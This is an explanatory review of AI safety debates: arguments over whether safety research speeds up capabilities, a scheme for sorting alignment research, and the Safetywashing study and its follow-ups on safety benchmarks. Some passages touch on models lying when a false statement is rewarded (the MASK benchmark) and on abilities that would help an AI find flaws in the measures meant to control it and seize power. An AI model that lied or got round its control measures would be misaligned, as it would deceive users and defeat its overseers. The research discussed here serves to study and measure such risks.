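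Christiano had a further reason to think that acceleration costs less than it seems to. An "overhang" is a gap between what existing technology could do and what people have so far got out of it. If researchers leave easy improvements unmade, others will make them quickly later, when AI is more dangerous. He gave a simple calculation. Suppose that making AI look a year more advanced today brings dangerous AI only half a year closer, because growth in computing power and investment takes time of its own. The world then loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If a year near the end is worth two years now, because safety researchers will have better systems to study and governments will be paying more attention, the two cancel out:

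−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0

He thought faster progress had probably been harmful since around the time of GPT-3, though less harmful than it looked, and he didn't claim that the real numbers balance.

Ngo objects that people in the field used this argument to defend speeding up almost everything. Some applied it to algorithms, others to investment or public awareness, and each assumed that something else would limit progress later. If they speed up every input, no such limit remains. Ngo recalls Altman arguing that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a future surplus of computing power. He later learned that Altman had been planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have added to the surplus.

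### Weighing costs or following a rule

Christiano also objected to comparing projects by their ratio of safety to capabilities. He imagined one project that produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, and another that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, where each unit takes a similar amount of work to discover. The second project's ratio is 10. The first project's is 1 divided by 0, which is undefined, but anyone ranking projects by ratio would treat it as infinite. By that standard, even a project that produced a hundredth of a unit of safety and no capabilities would beat the second project.

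Christiano preferred to subtract:

Value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the number of units of safety needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. The first project is worth 1 whatever X is, and the second is worth 10 − X, so the second is better if X is less than 9. If X is 2, the second project is worth 8. If X is 12, it is worth −2, which means it does more harm than good.

The formula resembles the paper's test for differential progress, but its multiplier, Christiano's X, measures how much harm the extra capability does. Researchers can't determine that from a plot, though they can estimate the paper's multiplier from existing models.

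In a comment on Conjecture's post, he estimated that capabilities externalities cancel between 1% and 10% of the value of safety work, and probably nearer 1%. He argued that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would reduce the field's output by considerably more than 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics. All else equal, he still favoured projects that accelerate capabilities as little as possible, but he didn't regard this as a major consideration.

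The best argument for a high X is that some safety work can't be sped up. According to *A note about differential technological development*, the scarce resource in alignment is work that has to happen in sequence, where each step depends on the one before. If a line of research needs 20 years however many people join it, and dangerous AI arrives in 15, ten extra units of other safety work may not help. Christiano saw timing almost the opposite way, and thought most of the safety community's current work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to the danger would be.

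Hendrycks accepted that improving the safety-capabilities ratio is the underlying goal, but denied that researchers should use it to make decisions. He drew on a distinction in moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which people use to choose what to do. The two can differ. For example, a doctor whose only aim is to help patients may do better to refuse all gifts from drug companies than to judge each one on its merits, since the gifts may affect the doctor's judgement.

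He argued that AI researchers face great uncertainty, strong competition and large rewards for making models more capable, and that they tend to believe what suits them, so they should aim for minimal externalities. He admitted that he might be unusually risk-averse and that researchers wouldn't always meet this standard. He had also put the burden of proof on those making claims for their work. Posting as Dan H, he objected to a robustness project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, partly because he had seen no empirical demonstration that such work could have limited externalities.

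Christiano was unmoved, and saw this as applying a strict moral rule where most of the good arguments for strict rules don't hold. He wrote that the question should be settled quantitatively, and that he hadn't seen a reasonable estimate that supported so much emphasis on externalities. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, written in the days of GPT-2, had already complained that nobody had studied the question systematically. The apparent consensus then was that safety researchers needn't worry, because someone else would do the same work within about six months. *Considerations* mostly agreed, but suspected motivated reasoning and groupthink.

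Numbers may not help much if people choose them to fit their conclusions. One commenter on *A note about differential technological development* observed that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach whatever verdict they like about their own work. In his account of the years since, Ngo largely describes people doing this, himself included. He once strongly downvoted a post that criticised the community's deference to AI companies, because he feared alienating OpenAI.

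This is good evidence that case-by-case judgement has worked badly, but weaker evidence for Hendrycks's rule, because researchers who follow the rule still have to decide what counts as a capability, and can also decide that in their own favour. As a remedy, Ngo instead asks researchers to choose as if they were setting a norm for many others, and to distrust arguments about marginal impact much as they would distrust an investor who promised to sell just before a bubble burst.

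Christiano was more sympathetic to Hendrycks on a narrower rule, that safety researchers shouldn't deliberately build larger models to study their dangers sooner. Research speeds up capabilities more when that is its aim, and he agreed with Hendrycks and Mazeika that most work needing stronger models can wait. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments to the contrary unpersuasive. Conjecture also said it worried more about deliberate acceleration in the name of safety than about acceleration as a side effect.

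### Sorting research by its method

Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems. It makes sense to ask how capable a model is, or how well its goals match someone's values, but it is much harder to classify research as either alignment or capabilities.

A rule against advancing capabilities is hard to apply, partly because important discoveries have many uses. Methods that help people catch a model's mistakes can also produce better training data, and interpretability can both reveal what a model is doing and help engineers improve its performance. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely hard, considers most existing research useless or harmful, while Christiano has defended work on RLHF and on agents built from language models. Most machine learning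 research does little for either safety or general capabilities, because it improves performance on some narrow task and won't generalise far.

Ngo suggests judging research by its approach instead. He favours work on worst-case behaviour, meaning rare and serious failures, over work on average performance. He also favours "cognitivist" research, which tries to understand what happens inside a model, over "behaviourist" research, which studies only what the model does. The terms come from psychology, where behaviourists held that scientists could not study mental states. He ranks engineering, which aims to make things work rather than to understand them, below both. He gives examples and acknowledges that placing them is subjective.

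| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Building larger models | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Science of optimisation | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. AI control means preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top left of the table and alignment research as work near the bottom right.

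Researchers can apply these criteria before they have results, which is an advantage over the two-step test. But the criteria don't measure externalities. Agent foundations is in the corner that Ngo likes best, yet he says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its work on the subject secret because it might advance capabilities. A later reviewer of the post accepted that much research is useful for both safety and capabilities, but still defended the ranking. The reviewer considered surface-level, fragile methods worse overall because they are often enough to make AI more capable but unlikely to be enough to align it.

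By 2026 Ngo had given up on the label "alignment research". In *What just happened?* he writes that it has become too corrupted to serve as a rallying cry, though he still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important.

### Making AIs better at alignment research

In 2026 the dispute resumed on LessWrong. AI systems could by then do a good deal of research, and some safety researchers wanted to make them better at the particular skills that alignment work needs. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny had suggested this as part of a plan for handing safety research over to AIs. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, had suggested making AIs better at strategy so that they might help bring about a pause in AI development. Hendrycks's rule would forbid much of this, since his list of general capabilities includes "reasoning", "planning" and "researching".

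One LessWrong author called the whole approach a bad bet. Current AIs are poor at messy conceptual reasoning and unreliable on tasks that have no checkable answer. These weaknesses hold back AI development as well as alignment, so a technique for overcoming them might spread beyond alignment research. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, began as a simple way to get better answers and led to models trained to reason. Faster progress would also leave less time for people whose work can't be hurried, such as those campaigning for a pause. The author also did not think AIs' lack of skill was the main obstacle to handing alignment research over to them. People would have to trust the AIs doing it, and nobody yet knows how to make models reliably honest.

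A researcher working on AI and philosophy replied that the externalities are small because companies already spend enormous sums on general capabilities. The researcher argued that a few outsiders can add little to that work but can greatly improve skills the companies neglect. The original poster doubted that both claims could be true, because if safety-relevant skills are easy to improve and overlap with general ones, then easy improvements to general capabilities must also remain.

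The researcher answered with an analogy. One of the last speakers of Ainu, an indigenous language of Japan, could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu but could hardly improve how they debate ethics in English, even though the two tasks overlap heavily. Philosophy might be similar. Developers can train models on mathematics and programming by rewarding answers that a computer has checked, but this doesn't work for most philosophical questions. Datasets and graders made for philosophy would therefore add little in the fields where companies have better methods.

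Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that safety researchers needn't advance capabilities because others will do so anyway. Here the same premise supports the opposite advice, because a small addition to an enormous effort does little harm. It does little good either, so the researcher recommended neglected skills over general ones.

However, neglect can make a skill more dangerous to work on. The same researcher was more worried about abilities that would help an AI seize power and that companies have little reason to train, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it. Because nobody else is working on these abilities, a small group of safety researchers could have a large effect. The original post's author conceded that philosophical skill is less likely than general reasoning to speed up AI development, and said they would change their mind if they saw examples of people improving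 a narrow skill in a language model by a method that doesn't carry over to other skills.

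## The Safetywashing study: do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Hendrycks and Christiano relied on examples and rough estimates when they argued about how much safety work advances capabilities. In July 2024, Hendrycks, Mazeika and ten co-authors, led by Richard Ren, published *Safetywashing*, which instead compares language models' rankings on safety benchmarks with their rankings on tests of general capability. If the two rankings nearly match, a developer can climb the safety ranking just by building a more capable model. The researchers concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

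### Two meanings of "safetywashing"

The word "safetywashing" comes from "greenwashing", the practice of misleading people about how environmentally friendly a company is. Adam Scholl described the AI version in a July 2022 LessWrong post, also called *Safetywashing*. His example of greenwashing was Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) lists ways an AI company might mislead people about its safety, such as choosing whichever idea of safety suits it best.

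Hendrycks commented under Scholl's post that this was why he and Mazeika had introduced x-risk sheets. A critic feared that the sheets would make safetywashing more common by getting more researchers to talk about safety. A reader of Vaintrob's post raised the more basic problem that people don't agree on the right approach to AI safety, whereas anyone can check a company's carbon emissions. Accusations of safetywashing could therefore be used to attack anyone with a different view.

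The 2024 study gives "safetywashing" a narrower meaning that researchers can test. It means presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The study attributes this partly to public relations, to researchers tailoring their grant applications, and to a habit of counting whatever safety teams publish as safety research.

### From test scores to a correlation

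The researchers began with a table of 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which include mathematics problems, medical exam questions and tests of common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none would dominate because of its units. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spreads the models out as much as possible. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and each model's value on it is its capabilities score:

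Capabilities score = w1z1 + w2z2 + … + w12z12

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The score captures 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. The scores range from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The last step is to rank the models by capabilities score and by safety benchmark, and to calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, the formula is:

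ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two lists rank five models identically except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. The researchers report ρ as a percentage and orient every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

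For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The authors treat anything below 40% as low. They also calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with the computing power used to train the models, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26.

### What the researchers found

The figures below are for chat models and come from the full preprint of *Safetywashing*. The abstract in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings is different and contains no figures.

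| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right or wrong | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
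| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Hendrycks himself helped create two of the benchmarks that correlate strongly with capabilities. ETHICS has the highest correlation in the table, and ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs that he had presented as a robustness test, has a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. These results make it harder to suspect that the researchers chose a method that favored their own work, although WMDP, from the same group, does well.

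A benchmark with a strongly negative capabilities correlation still tracks capability. WMDP biosecurity scores correlate with capability even more strongly than ETHICS scores do, but negatively. The researchers inverted the scores, so a model that knows more about dangerous biology counts as less safe. More capable models know more about most subjects, including this one, so they score worse. A developer therefore can't improve the score by scaling up, which is why the researchers consider such benchmarks resistant to safetywashing. But a developer could improve it by making the model worse at everything, so a better WMDP score shows differential progress only if the model keeps its other abilities.

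For adversarial robustness, which Hendrycks had recommended as a research area in 2022, the correlation with capabilities varies by benchmark. ANLI, an older set of questions chosen to fool the language models of its day, has a correlation of 81.5%, while benchmarks that use jailbreaks or attacks based on a model's gradients have low or negative correlations. Bias benchmarks also vary. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. Its correlation is −37.3% when the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so, and 76.8% when the passage does contain it. BBQ's creators included the second kind of question as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

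### How a metric can create the correlation

Calibration is the clearest case, because two metrics give very different results for the same answers from the same models. The Brier score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used here in place of the capabilities score. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error has a correlation of only 20.1%.

*Safetywashing* explains the difference by splitting the Brier score in two. In the simple case where a model always states the same confidence c and is right a proportion p of the time:

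Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy, regardless of its calibration. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 50% confidence also scores 0.25, all of it from the second term. RMS calibration error is the square root of the first term alone, which is 0.2 for the overconfident model and 0 for the calibrated one.

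RMS calibration error isn't always so independent of accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation is 47.9%, above the study's threshold for a low correlation. It falls to −7.0% after a standard correction to the models' confidence.

### Recommendations and the "bitter lesson"

"Safetywashing" recommends that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities, and that benchmark designers look for safety properties with low correlations. It also recommends that developers not claim improved safety without differential progress.

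Researchers could instead agree to use a correlated benchmark only for comparing methods on the same model. The authors doubt that such norms last. In early work on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures, Hendrycks used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. He and his co-authors would rather build the control into the benchmark.

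Their advice on choosing problems draws on Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton observed that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually overtake methods that rely on researchers' cleverness. The authors infer that if a safety property improves as models grow, capabilities researchers will deliver it anyway, and safety researchers should work on problems that scaling leaves unsolved or makes worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their forum post summarising the study, adds that this is urgent because safety may get only a small share of the computing power if AI systems take over AI research, and researchers shouldn't spend that share on goals that amount to making models smarter.

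This repeats the 2022 argument for leaving capabilities to others and adds a way to decide which problems to leave. But a high correlation shows only that a property improves with capability, not that it will become good enough in time. In the 2022 plot, anomaly detection performance rose with accuracy but would have reached only about 88% even at perfect accuracy. The 2024 study left out anomaly detection, transparency and trojans because they lacked well-established benchmarks.

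### The attack on alignment theory

The study's most provocative conclusion is that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". The authors use "alignment theory" to mean abstract arguments that start from a distant danger and reason down in several steps to claims about deep learning. They exempt broader speculation about risk from this criticism and credit it with useful ideas such as corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

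For most research areas, "Safetywashing" lists "dubious" arguments for and against working on them. On robustness, for example, one argument for the work is that optical illusions still fool people, so intelligence alone won't remove such weaknesses, and one against it is that a superintelligence wouldn't fall for trivial tricks. The measurements support neither argument in general, since scores rise with capability on some robustness benchmarks but not on others.

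This shows that plausible arguments conflict, which is a good reason to measure. It is weaker evidence that theorists predict badly, because the authors didn't ask any theorists to forecast the correlations. Many of the arguments also concern systems far more capable than the 26 models. One is that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations when its goals don't, which a test of helpfulness in ordinary conversation would not reveal. The authors concede in a footnote to their post that a highly correlated benchmark may fail to measure the property it was built to measure.

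*Safetywashing* has a similar gap in its treatment of scalable oversight. GPQA's questions are meant for experiments on whether people can get truthful answers from systems that know more than they do. *Safetywashing* reports how many of the questions models answer correctly by themselves, which naturally rises with capability and doesn't show whether any oversight method works. The paper responds that current evaluations don't separate oversight from capability, and that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" for work on improving mathematical performance.

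### What a correlation across models can show

Readers of the forum post questioned the method. One pointed out that the correlations reflect how developers have built models so far. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training, which could raise their safety scores even if capability had no effect. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive. The reader also noted that researchers could lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models with extra safety training.

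One author agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't establish a cause, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which problems will persist. The author thought the method made most sense among models trained in similar ways.

The study's appendix shows how much training models for conversation affects the results. For human jailbreaks, the correlation is −79.2% for base models, which have not yet had this training, and −31.4% for chat models. For ambiguous BBQ questions, it is 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models. The authors write that using base models generally doesn't change the analysis markedly, but for these benchmarks it does. Results can also change over time. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more misconceptions, but the trend later reversed.

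The objection complicates the "bitter lesson". The authors hope for training methods that make safety improve along with capability. If safety researchers found one and every developer adopted it, the correlation would rise. A high correlation can therefore mean that scale solved a problem or that safety research did, and safety researchers could have skipped the work only in the first case.

Another reader argued that the slope matters more than the correlation. If the weakest model scored 50.0 on a benchmark and the strongest 50.5, with every other model between them in order of capability, the correlation would be 100%. But nobody could present that half-point gain as a breakthrough, and a safety method that added ten points would stand out. The author who replied conceded that the team hadn't thought closely about whether slopes were preferable, and had used correlations mainly to have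 one standard measure.

The small sample is a further weakness. The study's tables give no confidence intervals, but Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation, gives rough ones. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, has a correlation of 0.621. With 26 models, the 95% interval for that correlation would run from about 0.3 to 0.8, and Chatbot Arena has results for fewer than 26. It could therefore plausibly belong with the low correlations or with ETHICS. The real uncertainty is larger still, because eight of the 26 models belong to one family, Qwen-1.5, and are not independent. The extreme results are more reliable, and the same calculation gives an interval of about 0.64 to 0.92 for ETHICS.

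A benchmark's correlation with capabilities across models describes ordinary progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked in 2022 what a particular method does to a model's safety and capabilities, and even a precise correlation wouldn't answer that. If a new training method raises a model's TruthfulQA score by eight points and leaves its capabilities unchanged, that is differential progress by the two-step test, however high the benchmark's correlation. Safetywashing accepts this for the Brier score, which it says may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. The correlation is best read as a measure of how easily someone could misuse a benchmark, and a researcher who wants to defend a particular result still has to run the two-step test.

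### Later benchmarks and repeat analyses

All the 2024 figures are for models that newer ones have since replaced. In the study's appendix, GPT-4o was already clearly ahead of the 26 open models. Researchers have repeated parts of the analysis on newer systems and built benchmarks that follow the study's advice.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had urged in 2022. The researchers put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a misleading press release. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes. If the earlier statement contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute correlates at 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

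The scoring may account for part of the negative figure, because a model without a consistent belief can't be scored as lying, and smaller models are less consistent. But Ren and colleagues also tested a safety method on a single model, and found that instructing Llama-2-7B to be honest raised its honesty score by 12.2 percentage points.

In the broadest repeat analysis, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that results on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capabilities benchmarks than to other benchmarks for the same safety concept. The exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests or refuse too many harmless ones. The findings held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

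They also found that safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing often rank models quite differently, so a low capabilities correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format (whether a language model graded the answers) predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Some of the 2024 correlations may therefore arise because ETHICS and TruthfulQA resemble ordinary exams. Format can't explain all of them, since a language model grades MT-Bench and its capabilities correlation is still 78.7%.

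Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that correlations from small samples can be unstable. They studied R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across nine models, but 0.16 across twenty. The choice of metric also mattered, because R-Judge's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. The headline score also rewards labelling records unsafe indiscriminately. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

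AI agents can also seem safe because they are incapable, since an agent that can't work a phone can't do much harm with it. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports that, across eight phone-using agents, general capability correlated at 0.906 with one of its measures and at 0.239 with another, which was designed to capture safe behaviour. Eight agents are too few to show that the second measure is independent of capability, because the interval for its correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8 by the same rough calculation as before.

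The study has also influenced work outside safety. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, cites the Safetywashing study as the closest precedent for its own method.

Safety benchmarks could correlate less with capabilities and still measure safety poorly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, which don't account for how severe a failure is or how often the situation arises. In one of its examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of test requests for hateful content and 84.8% of those for sexual content, but people request sexual content far more often. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about 7 failures per 100,000 queries for hateful content and about 900 for sexual content.
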